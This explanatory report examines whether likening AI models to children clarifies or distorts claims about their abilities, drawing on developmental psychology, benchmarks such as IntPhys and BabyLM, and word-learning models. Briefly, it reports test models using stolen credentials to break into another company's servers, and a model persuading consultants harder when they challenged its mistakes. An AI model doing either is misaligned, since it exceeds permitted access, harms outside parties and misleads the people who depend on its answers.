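# Do Comparisons with Child Development Help or Mislead Reasoning about AI Capabilities?

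## What the comparison claims, and how children and models learn

People have compared artificial intelligence to children for about as long as the field has existed. *Formal Raising* (2026) recounts that Alan Turing suggested writing a child-like program and educating it, and people now describe chatbots and the language models behind them in terms of childhood. Much of this language is only descriptive, but some of it implies predictions about how capable a system is, what it will be able to do next, whether its faults will pass and how to make it behave.

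In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, was sentient. He told the Washington Post that if he had not known it was a computer program, he would have thought it was "a 7-year-old, 8-year-old kid that happens to know ..." (Tiku, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*). According to Lemoine's own account in Prater's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022), Google put him on leave after he published transcripts of his conversations with the system.

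The following year, the writer Elizabeth Spiers compared chatbots to her eight-year-old son in a New York Times essay. Spiers wrote that AI was "in the phase when kids live like tiny energetic monsters" and needed parenting. *ChatGPT is More Like Google Maps Than a Chimpanzee*, a newsletter essay by someone whose job was to evaluate and steer a language model, quotes the passage and adds that its writer's team had often used the parent-child comparison at work.

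In a more recent case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported in a subheading of their Associated Press story, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, that some experts see the breach as a sign of AI's "growing pains". The expert they quote beneath it, John Thickstun of Cornell University, instead said that the capabilities that let a model attack a computer system also help people defend one.

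### Four claims in one comparison

Talk of this kind conflates four claims, each of which can be true when the others are false. The first, about order, is that models acquire abilities in the same sequence as children. The second, about level, is that a model's overall ability matches that of a child of some age. The third, about outgrowing, is that a model's present failures will disappear as models advance, as a child's do with age. The fourth, about upbringing, is that people can form an AI's values the way they form a child's, through care and example. Lemoine's remark is about level. Spiers went from outgrowing ("phase") to upbringing within a few sentences, as if the second followed from the first.

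One comparison concerns the order in which children and models learn grammar. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, and tested their grammar every 100 steps of training. They compared the results with recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to nearly six years, who produce simple sentences first, then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses. In 46 of the 48 models, verb agreement in the matching English constructions emerged in the same order. This shared order doesn't show that the models had the overall ability of a child of any age. They were trained only on encyclopedia text, and on a third of the study's 96 language tests, at least some of them failed.

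The evidence for order is thin, because three skills can come in only six orders and the models improved on all three from the start, at different speeds, instead of learning them one at a time. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) rejects the comparison, arguing that the stages of child language do not resemble the way models pick up patterns.

Level can hold without order. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, gave models that handle both images and text six tasks that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had done in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The models did fairly well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, and hovered around chance on mental rotation, which means recognising a shape after someone has turned it. Average the six scores and some model might well land on the same total as a group of eight-year-olds. It would have got there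 by a different route. The children were relatively better than the models at addition and worse at fractions, and they found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, where the models showed the reverse. (The larger models did broadly share the children's ranking of the six tasks by difficulty, though less closely than one random half of the children matched the other half. Difficulty is also only a stand-in for order of acquisition, because the study tested finished models.)

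Chess programs are the clearest example of outgrowing. Early ones blundered against amateurs, and later ones beat every grandmaster. They improved without going through the stages of a young player, matching a child of any age in general ability, or being brought up by anyone.

As for upbringing, the newsletter's author describes choosing good responses and training a model to imitate them. Even if this had worked perfectly, so that the model learned its manners by example, as children partly do, we could not infer the order in which its abilities develop, how capable it is, or whether its factual mistakes would persist. The author doubted that the training had worked that well. Parents can usually recognise a child's motives because their own minds work in much the same way, but nobody on the team could be sure what the model would do after launch, and scolding it did not help.

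### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are random too.

Pretraining, the first and largest phase, changes that. The training program feeds in real text and compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.69 if the model gave that token one chance in two, and 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. An algorithm called backpropagation, which Lin (2025) explains in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*,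 sends the error backward through the network and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over an enormous quantity of text produces a base model, which can continue any passage plausibly but hasn't been specifically trained to answer questions or follow instructions.

Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they continue the same kind of training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, which are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a second model trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Either way, the model gets better at whatever the score measures,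 which can differ from what the developers intended.

After training, a model is normally used with its weights fixed. Lin describes language models as "frozen at a fixed training cutoff", the date on which their training text ends. A user who corrects a chatbot may get better answers for the rest of the conversation, because the correction becomes part of the text the model takes in. Search tools and stored notes can supply newer information in the same way. But the weights don't change until the company trains the model again or replaces it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 separately from GPT-3, although the shared name makes them look more like one growing individual than they are.

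### How a child develops

A child learns and acts at the same time, with one brain, for years. Part of the child's development is maturation, biological growth that doesn't come from teaching. A four-year-old can hold more in mind than a two-year-old and has better control over hands, tongue and attention, and each of these gains lets the child learn things that weren't possible before.

Children also seek out experience. They drop things, put them in their mouths, and stare longest at what puzzles them. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Rochester's *How artificial general intelligence could learn like a human*, thinks ideas from neuroscience and child development would solve many problems with AI algorithms. The article lists exploration and curiosity among the habits some AI researchers have begun to copy.

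*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes what psychologists know about theory of mind, the understanding that others have beliefs and wishes of their own. Children develop it between about three and seven, helped by pretend play, conversations about what somebody wants or thinks, and joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing together. Its development also goes along with learning verbs for mental states, negation, and sentences that contain another sentence, such as "she thinks that it's raining". A language model encounters the same material second-hand, in large amounts of text. The paper suggests that fairy tales, novels and film scripts can together serve as a large training set for theory of mind. If a model then passes a test that five-year-olds pass, it has learned to do so in a very different way from the children.

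*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) contrasts models, which typically learn to predict the next token of a large, unchanging body of text, with humans, whose learning is interactive, biologically constrained and socially supported. Language models also train on far more language than any child hears, as Tan and colleagues point out, and on far less of every other kind of input.

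### Piaget's stages

The idea that children pass through fixed stages owes most to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists his four stages with approximate ages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to 18 months, thinking begins to grow out of perceiving and acting. In the preoperational stage, from two to seven, children can think about things that are not in front of them. In the concrete operational stage, from seven to eleven, they can think through a situation without acting it out. In the formal operational stage, from about twelve, they reason abstractly and test hypotheses.

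In Piaget's best-known demonstration, an experimenter pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one. Children in the preoperational stage tend to say there is now more water, while older children know the amount hasn't changed. Piaget thought the error reflected a whole way of thinking, which would reorganise at the next stage, and that every child went through the stages in the same order. If minds develop like that, a single well-chosen test reveals a good deal about what else a child can do. Much of the appeal of calling a model "a seven-year-old" depends on this assumption, as do the mental-age scores and preschooler-to-PhD scales that people have applied to AI.

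Later research found development much less orderly. Piaget judged whether infants knew that a hidden object still exists by whether they reached for it, which they start doing at around eight months. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman instead measured how long infants looked. Five-month-olds looked longer when a screen seemed to swing back through the space where a hidden box should have been, as if they had expected the box to stop it, though psychologists still disagree about how much understanding a long look reveals. Abilities that should appear together also develop at different times. A child who knows that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change their number may go on believing for years that changing an object's shape changes its weight. Robert Siegler's studies of children's arithmetic found that individual children used several strategies in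 the same period, both good and bad, and that the mix shifted gradually.

Timing also depends on what a child hears. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) notes that children learning Italian or Mandarin use grammatical subjects as adults do at around two, while children learning English do so only by four. If all mental abilities developed on a single schedule, a two-year gap between children who are otherwise developing normally would be unlikely. An age label therefore gives only a rough summary of a child's abilities, even before it is applied to a model.

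Even without distinct stages, researchers can still study the order in which abilities appear. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) places itself in a tradition going back to Piaget and examines which abilities emerge first as a model trains, because an ability that always comes earlier may be a precondition for the later one.

### What a test score shows

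Any comparison between a child and a model relies on tests, and tests can overstate or understate ability. Linguists and psychologists therefore distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a learner does on the test. Nested sentences are the usual example. Most listeners can follow "The rat the cat chased escaped" but not "The rat the cat the dog bit chased escaped," although the second sentence only applies the same rule once more. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) attributes the failure to limited working memory rather than missing grammar, which would explain why the difficulty grows with each level of nesting.

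The same paper argues that current language models show no meaningful distinction of this kind, because there is no reason to think that extra time or memory would change how they handle such sentences. That may be right about nested sentences, but as a general view of models it is hard to reconcile with what Tan and colleagues found when they varied the instructions on their tests. One small model, Qwen 0.8B, scored from 48.2% to 84.1% on the same vocabulary test depending on the wording of the prompt. In mathematics, an instruction to work step by step, which in effect gives the model more time, raised its score from 29.6% to 57.0%. An age estimate based on these scores would therefore depend on the prompt used.

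Test scores can also overstate what a model has learned. A model can get the verb right in "the cat of the lady is hungry" by matching it to the nearest noun, but this shortcut fails in "the cat of the ladies is hungry". Evanson and colleagues' 48 models passed the test as a whole, but when the two kinds of sentence were scored separately, the models did no better than chance on sentences with relative clauses whose nouns differed in number. This also weakens the finding about order, because the models reached the last of the three skills in the children's sequence only by using the shortcut.

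Psychologists have long dealt with such problems because they study subjects who cannot explain themselves. With babies, experimenters measure gaze or the rate of sucking, both of which increase when something surprising happens. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and wants to study it by adapting the methods developed for babies and animals. As a caution, Mitchell cites a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it. Researchers can borrow these methods without accepting any of the four claims.

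### When an analogy supports a prediction

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a test for arguments of this form in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She separated the similarities between two things from the causal connections inside each. A similarity supports a prediction only if it helps cause the predicted result and nothing known about the second case rules that cause out. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure in rats will probably do so in people if it works through an enzyme that both species have. Both species also have hair, but that similarity doesn't support the prediction because hair plays no part in the drug's effect.

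*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* similarly warns that a model's learning curve can resemble a child's even if the two learners share no mechanism of change. It recommends altering the training data, their order or the architecture, then checking whether the course of development shifts as the theory predicts. One reason for caution, which Shah and Varma (2025) give in *The potential*, is that a child-like sequence in a model might simply reflect the order in which it received its training text.

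The argument "children outgrow this error, so models will" depends on why children outgrow it. Children learning English say things like "he eat cookies" for years and then stop. During those years they hear more English, their memory and control of speech mature, and listeners respond to them, all of which contribute to the change. *Measuring Form and Function* reports that children learning Spanish rarely make this error. They mature at the same pace, so growing older cannot be the whole explanation, even in children, and the language they hear plays a large part.

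When an error disappears between separately trained versions of a model, the cause is a change by the developers, not maturation. They may have used more training text or a different mixture, a larger network, a new scoring rule, or a tool such as a calculator. Only some of these changes have a counterpart in childhood. Greater exposure to language is one, so the analogy lends some support to predictions about errors caused by too little exposure. The agreement errors in GPT-2 are probably of this kind. The small models, trained on 181 megabytes of text, failed on the mismatched relative clauses, while a larger GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes got more than 75% of such sentences right. Because model size and the amount of data both changed, we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

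Confident falsehoods, which the industry calls hallucinations, look different. In April 2024 a former Google researcher predicted that they would be solvable within a year (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*). Whether or not the researcher had children in mind, the forecast treated hallucinations as a fault the technology would soon leave behind. Two years later Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported that the problem persisted because developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. The article also describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes and the model tried harder to persuade them instead of correcting itself. If Axios' explanation is right, a bigger model trained toward the same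 goals could keep producing falsehoods, more fluently written, until those goals change.

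## Building a machine that starts as an infant

Child development can also guide how an AI is built. An engineer can build a program with something like an infant's abilities and let it learn the rest, rather than program an adult's abilities directly. The engineer must then decide how much to build in from the start, and people have given very different answers.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) made the proposal at the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. The proposal began as a way to save time and labour in programming a machine to play the game well. Turing guessed that such a program would need no more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, about 125 megabytes. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that pace, sixty people could finish in fifty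 years (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion) if they took no days off and "nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, and that a programmer might need to write only the initial state. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the program would be short. He thought teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one version, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it.

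Turing proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments, which he meant for skills rather than morals. The machine would repeat whatever it had done shortly before a reward and avoid whatever had preceded a punishment, which is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. But each reward or punishment conveys at most one yes or no. Turing imagined a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every "no". With 26 letters and a space, even perfect guessing takes about 4.75 answers per character (log₂ 27). The poem has forty lines, or roughly 1,200 characters, so the child would need more than 5,000 answers. The teacher therefore also needs a language for stating facts and giving orders. Today's developers get around the same limit by pretraining models on text, where every token supplies a correction, before training them with rewards.

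Turing thought the machine could manage without legs and possibly without eyes, since Helen Keller had learned without sight or hearing. He was unsure whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess, or to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He thought people should try both.

### Cog

In *Building Brains for Bodies* (1993), Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein of MIT planned a robot, Cog, that would learn to think by building on bodily experience, moving on to more and more abstract tasks. They believed that human thought depends on having a human body, so a machine without one would not develop anything similar. Brooks was known for insect-like robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, with no internal map or plan. Cog had a head, a torso, arms, cameras and microphones, but no legs. The philosopher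 Daniel Dennett, who worked with the team, expected it to go through a long artificial infancy despite its adult size.

Cog's builders used infant research to decide the order in which the robot would learn skills. Babies learn to direct their gaze before they can reach accurately, so the team had Cog learn to look at a target first and then use its gaze to correct its arm. Brian Scassellati drew on psychologists' accounts of joint attention to program Cog to find faces and eyes, and to distinguish things that move by themselves from things that have been pushed. Later, Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had Cog poke at objects to discover where each one ended and the background began, much as a baby might.

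By the time work stopped in 2003, Cog could do these things, turn a crank and play with a Slinky. It had not gone on to language or abstract thought, probably in part because each skill needed its own specially designed learning procedure, so learning to reach did little to help the robot learn anything else. Children's early skills seem to help them learn later ones, and the plan relied on the same thing happening in the robot.

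The reasoning behind Cog persisted after the project ended. In *Raising an AI Teenager*, Stinson argues that "understanding the world requires experience of it, not just statistical information about it", and doubts that more data and faster processors alone will produce general intelligence.

### Piaget's stages as a specification

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj adapted Piaget's stages for software in *Stages of Cognitive Development in Uncertain-Logic-Based AI Systems* (2007). They considered systems that attach probabilities to statements and draw conclusions from them. Such a system could make an enormous number of inferences at any moment, most of them useless, so it needs a way to choose among them. Goertzel and Bugaj defined each stage by how the system chooses. At the infantile stage it follows fixed,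 built-in rules. At the concrete stage it adapts the rules to what worked in similar cases. At the formal stage it reasons about how to reason. At a final, reflexive stage, which they added to Piaget's, it can rewrite its own internal structure.

These definitions are more precise than most talk of AI growing up, because a programmer could check which stage a system had reached. But they describe how a system controls its inference, whereas Piaget based his stages on what children got right and wrong. So a program that adapts its rules might fail the water-glass test even when one with fixed rules passes.

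Two years later, Goertzel and Bugaj proposed an "AGI Preschool", a virtual nursery school with areas for activities such as building with blocks and pretend play. Human teachers would join in and judge how the system did across all the areas, since programmers can tune a system to pass almost any single test. The preschool remained mostly a design. Goertzel's group did teach virtual dogs simple tricks by demonstration, but no system is known to have worked through the preschool's curriculum, and other laboratories did not adopt it.

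### Machine Common Sense

A larger effort began in October 2018 with a call for proposals, DARPA's *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018). DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted models with the abilities of an 18-month-old in three areas of core knowledge: objects, agents and places. In this report's terms, it set a target for level but not order, because the models did not have to acquire these abilities in the sequence children do. Teams could choose how much to build in. By the fourth year, DARPA wanted a model to match human performance on 80% of the milestones that tested its expectations and 50% of those that required it to solve problems.

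The main test, which psychologists call violation of expectation, came from research on infants. It relies on babies looking longer at events that seem impossible, as they did with the screen and the hidden box.

A machine has no gaze to time, so researchers calculate a measure of surprise instead. If a model predicts video, they can compare its prediction for each moment *t*, x̂ₜ, with what the clip shows, xₜ. The model's surprise at the clip is the average difference, (1/T) Σ d(x̂ₜ, xₜ), where T is the number of moments and d is some measure of difference. They compare two clips that are alike except that something impossible happens in one, and mark the model right if that clip has the higher surprise. Guessing scores 50%. Other systems output a rating of how plausible a clip is.

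Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022) describe building such tests for DARPA in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*. In one, an object passes behind two screens in a row, and in the impossible version it never appears in the gap between them. To see what caused a failure, they varied the type of movement, the presence of screens and the familiarity of the object. Together with the possible and impossible versions, this made 24 conditions. Because babies have already learned about objects elsewhere when they come to the laboratory, the evaluators gave the teams only possible scenes to practise on and held back some shapes and movements for the test.

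The systems did better on possible scenes when nothing hid the object, and better when it moved in a straight line than when it flew in an arc. All were more likely to call a possible scene impossible than to call an impossible scene possible. Scoring clips in pairs helps address this bias, which can make a system look more capable than it is, since one that called every scene impossible would catch every violation.

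*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) compares what 11-month-olds and neural networks expect of agents, using the same cartoons of simple shapes moving around a grid. The babies looked longer when a shape that had always gone to one object went to a different one, and when a shape kept taking a roundabout path after the obstacle was gone. The networks failed to capture these expectations. But the babies showed no reliable surprise on some of the other tasks, including one that tested whether they expected a newcomer to share the first shape's goal. A perfect score on this benchmark would therefore not match infants' performance.

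DARPA doesn't seem to have published final results against its yearly targets, but DARPA (2022) reported that robotic systems trained only in simulation had become better at grasping objects and adapting to obstacles. The programme's manager hoped eventually for a robot technician, which Popular Science's *Why DARPA wants its robots to think like kids* described as still a long way off. The tests may prove to be the programme's most useful product, because the evaluators released them for anyone to use.

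The same programme had a parallel track that didn't model infancy. Teams were to build a system that learned common sense by reading the Web, and by the fourth year it had to answer 80% of the questions correctly on each of five test sets. Only one set, SWAG, was ready when the call came out. In SWAG, a system picks the most likely continuation of a described scene. BERT, a language model that Google researchers had published eight days before the call, had already scored 86.3% on it. Researchers then made a harder version, HellaSwag, and GPT-4 scored 95.3% on that in 2023. These scores show how quickly text prediction reached one of the programme's goals. They don't show which track taught more about hidden objects, because multiple-choice questions in English suit a model trained on English.

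Some of the better evidence for building in infant-like knowledge comes from a model that Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It received each scene already divided into separate objects and tracked them one by one. Western Sydney University's *Researchers trained an AI model to ‘think’ like a baby* explains the idea behind it, that infants start with some expectations about objects, such as that a hidden one still exists, rather than learning everything from scratch. The model detected impossible events better than versions without the object-based design. Susan Hespos, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on the work, told Scientific American that "learning from experience goes far. But only so far." The comparison shows that dividing a scene into objects helps, but it doesn't rule out that a model could learn to do so from more video. IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and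 Harvard release “Common Sense AI” dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) left the same question open for agents, concluding that a model needs representations of how agents plan but could either learn them or have them built in.

### A physics score that collapsed

By 2025, V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns by predicting the hidden parts of videos, had a published score of 99.7 to 100% on IntPhys, a standard set of paired clips in which one of each pair shows an impossible event. This seemed to show that a machine could learn how objects behave from video. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a flaw in the clips. The impossible ones were made by joining the start of one computer-generated clip to the end of another. The two carried slightly different visual noise, one or two grey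 levels out of 255, so the noise changed at the join. A simple detector that looked for this change, and had no representation of objects, picked out the impossible clip in 99.8% of 6,480 pairs.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, removed the difference in noise and tested the models again. The score of their own best model fell from 99.4% to 70.8%, still the highest. The score of V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to the earlier model, fell from 92.4% to 64.6%. Like the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, the models had apparently been responding to a cue that the experimenters hadn't noticed. They still scored above chance, so they had learned something about how objects behave, but much less than the original scores suggested.

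On a newer test, IntPhys 2, all the video-prediction models tested scored at chance. In a harder format without pairs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 77.4% and Google's Gemini-4 Argon 74.6%. So on this test, general-purpose models did better than models that learn about the world by watching it, as a baby partly does. But Gemini-4 Argon scored only 50.8%, no better than guessing, on a shell game in which it had to learn which sound went with which swap of the cups and then follow the ball by sound alone. People scored 84.4%. A baby would surely fail this game too, so the result shows a gap between models and adults but doesn't show whether a model has an infant's grasp of objects.

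### The core-knowledge argument

Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, think that missing core knowledge explains a much wider weakness. They begin by observing that a small change to the details of a problem can ruin a language model's performance, and that models fail at counting and other things children find easy while solving mathematics problems that challenge professionals. The second pattern is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

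They argue that children's complex abilities build on simple ones. Arithmetic, for example, depends on knowing that rearranging objects doesn't change their number. Learning to take another person's point of view prepares the child to work out what that person intends. A model that picks up the advanced skill without the simple one can't rely on the simple one when the details change, so its performance is brittle. On this account, the missing simple skills explain both observations.

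Their main evidence is *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024), in which Li, Gao and colleagues tested models on twelve abilities using pictures and videos adapted from developmental psychology. GPT-4o came close to human performance at understanding intentions, which children manage at six or seven at the earliest. It failed badly at judging how a scene looks from someone else's position, which some children can do at three. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones. Luo, Li and Deng also co-wrote that study. The models it tested are now old, although later tests such as BabyVision examine a similar gap.

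The GPT-4o result also counts against the theory. If understanding intentions builds on perspective-taking, a model that lacks perspective-taking shouldn't come close to human performance at understanding intentions. Luo and colleagues can reply that the model's success was brittle, but they would then need to show that this skill fails more easily in GPT-4o than in a model that is capable of perspective-taking. They also concede that a machine might develop robust reasoning differently from humans, in which case the dependence seen in children wouldn't apply to it.

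They consider three reasons why models might lack core knowledge. Babies may have innate faculties that models lack. The knowledge may be somewhere in the network but too scattered to use, because many passages assume that objects stay the same and few state it. Or training on simple and advanced material at the same time may hinder models, whereas children learn the simple material first. In their view, none of these reasons means that the current architecture can't acquire core knowledge.

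Luo and colleagues therefore propose changing the training data. They would use a physics simulator to generate a vast number of variations on classic experiments and train models on them. One such experiment is Piaget's three-mountains task, in which a child looks at a model landscape and picks the photograph that matches what a doll on another side of it can see. The danger is that a model would learn the experiments without acquiring the ability, as the IntPhys models learned to spot the joins, so higher scores on the three-mountains task would prove little. The theory predicts that a model trained this way becomes steadier on advanced problems that look nothing like the training, but Luo and colleagues leave that experiment for later.

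### Capable systems that skipped infancy

The developers of the most capable systems, GPT-6 Astra and its rivals, mixed easy and difficult material in pretraining from the start, rather than first teaching the systems an infant's grasp of objects. Each system began as a network with random weights and a general learning rule, which is very close to the notebook Turing compared a child's brain to. In that respect, this approach is closer to his plan than Machine Common Sense was. But Turing was wrong to expect that the machine would need only about as much education as a child.

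The success of these systems refutes the strong claim that a machine must go through something like infancy before it can do advanced mathematics, write software or hold a conversation. Stinson's complaint that trained models "can parrot information, but can't actually do much" also looks wrong now. Anyone who forecast AI progress in 2018 by comparing machines' common sense with an 18-month-old's would have badly underestimated what machines could do by 2023.

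These models could still lack core knowledge despite their advanced skills, which is the pattern Luo and colleagues describe. Building a machine that starts as an infant could also still work, since nobody has tried it with comparable resources. The grant for Machine Common Sense's evaluation team was $1,999,774 over five years, according to Moore's curriculum vitae, while the leading AI companies spend billions of dollars a year.

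The infant route might also need less data, or suit robots better, since they have to deal with objects and places. Chen Yu, a psychologist who records what toddlers see through head-mounted cameras, estimates that large models train on ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as a child hears, Oppenheimer (2026) reports in *Baby Geniuses*. Yu's group found that toddlers learned words more efficiently when they did the pointing themselves than when they followed a parent's lead. A robot could do the same, unlike a model that trains on a fixed collection of text. Yu is now helping to lead a $30 million research centre that will study robots living and working among people, partly to see whether what works for toddlers also works for robots.

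## Training models on what a child hears

Children learn to talk from a small amount of language. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that they hear 100,000 to a million words a month, and gives 30 to 40 million words by age three as an approximate upper bound. Developers routinely train large models on trillions of words. A child who heard a million words every month would need more than 80,000 years to hear one trillion.

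Researchers call this difference the data gap, and it allows a fairly direct test of whether models learn the way children do. If they do, a model trained on a child's input should end up knowing roughly what the child knows, and it should learn especially well from child-like speech in a child-like order. Another view is that a neural network is a general pattern learner whose performance depends on how much text it gets and how informative that text is, and that words addressed to a toddler have no special value. Several groups have now trained models on child-sized amounts of language, so we can check both predictions against the results.

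### A model of word learning

Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, started from an older idea that evidence for a word collects like water in a bucket. Each time a child hears "dog", a drop falls into that word's bucket, and when the bucket is full the child has learned the word. Some words have bigger buckets than others. Frank wanted to know whether the drops get bigger as the child gets older.

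In the mathematical version, a child's ability at age t, in months, is

θ(t) = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H

with natural logarithms. ξ (xi) stands for how efficiently this particular child learns. a₀ is a reference age of 18 months, at which the middle term is zero. H is the number of waking hours in a month, about 365, and is the same for every child. κ (kappa) is the acceleration, which controls how steeply ability rises with age. Every word has a difficulty, δ (delta), and the odds that the child says the word are exp(θ − δ). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a child whose ability equals a word's difficulty has odds of 1, or a 50% chance.

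Combining the two formulas gives odds of H × exp(ξ − δ) × (t/a₀)^κ. Age appears only in the last factor, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by 2^κ. If κ is 1, the odds double, as they would if drops of a constant size fell at a constant rate. If κ is 10, the odds rise by a factor of 1,024. If a 15-month-old has odds of 1 to 100 of saying a word, the child's chance of saying it at 30 months would be about 2% with a κ of 1 and about 91% with a κ of 10.

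Frank fitted this model to records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in three datasets of American English, one of Norwegian and one of Japanese. For each child, parents had completed a standard vocabulary checklist at least three times, ticking the words the child said. The repeated checklists matter because a large vocabulary at a single age could reflect either a high ξ or a high κ. The estimates of κ for the five datasets ran from 10.6 to 13.3. A version with κ fixed at 1 fitted far worse. To fit the data, it had to spread the learning of the checklist's words from the age of 5 months to 254 months, or just over 21 years.

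The language models in the study were copies of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. A three-year-old has heard roughly 24 million words. For each word on the checklist, Frank tracked the model's error, −log p, and measured how steeply it fell as training data accumulated, in units that match κ. Within a training run, the values clustered around 1. Because a run repeats the same text up to 20 times, unlike a child's experience, Frank also trained 180 separate models on 18 different amounts of text, from half a million words to the full 24 million. These models showed no acceleration either. When Frank measured the children's records the same way, their κ stayed far above 1.

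### Constant returns

The result for GPT-2 fits what engineers had already observed in much larger models. A widely used scaling law is

L = E + B/D^β

where L is the model's average error and D is the number of words in its training data. E is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. B and β (beta) are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. For the models trained on CHILDES, Frank got an E of about 2.94, a B of about 312 and a β of about 0.32.

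Only the second term, the removable error, can shrink. Doubling D multiplies it by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.8, so each doubling of the data removes about a fifth of the remaining removable error, whether the model has read one million words or ten million. With these constants, the removable error falls from about 4.7 at half a million words to about 1.4 at 24 million. Each doubling needs twice as many new words as the one before, so a word late in training improves the model less than an early one. In Frank's account of children, the share removed increases with age.

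The paper lists several limitations. Parents' reports reflect how talkative a child is as well as which words the child knows. The case for acceleration depends on how well a formula fits the data, since nobody varied what the children heard. Most children had too few checklists to estimate their own κ reliably. The language models were very small by current standards.

A high κ could also have a cause other than acceleration. κ measures how abruptly children go from not saying a word to saying it. If all drops were the same size but a child started saying a word only when the word's bucket reached a fixed line, the switch would still be abrupt and the formula would give a high κ. Frank allowed some words to have sharper switches than others, and κ stayed high, but this check can't detect a sharpness that all words share. Such a line might also explain some of the contrast with GPT-2, because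 a model's error on a word falls gradually and has no such line.

Independent evidence suggests that children get better at learning words. A one-year-old may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it. In 1978 Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett reported asking preschoolers for "the chromium tray, not the blue one", and some of the children still remembered weeks later that "chromium" named a colour. So the direction of Frank's result is probably right, even if children don't improve as fast as a κ of 11 implies.

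Frank considers two main explanations. One is maturation. Memory and the speed of recognising words improve a great deal in the first three years, so an older child gets more out of each sentence. The other is that children learn how to learn. A child who knows "cup", sees a cup and a whisk on the table, and hears "pass me the whisk" can work out what "whisk" means. Children also use grammar and guesses about what the speaker wants to narrow down a new word's meaning. More speech probably isn't the explanation, since the amount children heard per hour hardly changed with age in four sets of recordings.

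A GPT-2 model doesn't mature, because its size and architecture stay fixed during training. It is less clear whether ordinary pretraining on as many words as a child hears can teach a model to learn faster, and the answer may depend on the model's design.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Since 2023, entrants in the yearly BabyLM Challenge have competed to find better designs for language models trained on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. A five-year-old has heard about 50 million. The organisers supply a collection of text, of which a little under 30% is CHILDES and the rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles, other conversations and simplified Wikipedia articles. Entrants can use their own text instead. A further limit, introduced in 2025, usually allows ten passes over the text. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and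 Goes Multilingual* that earlier entrants had gained by repeating the text many more times, which favoured groups with more computing power and had no parallel in childhood. Entrants must also submit copies of the model from different points in training, which lets others study the order in which it acquires abilities.

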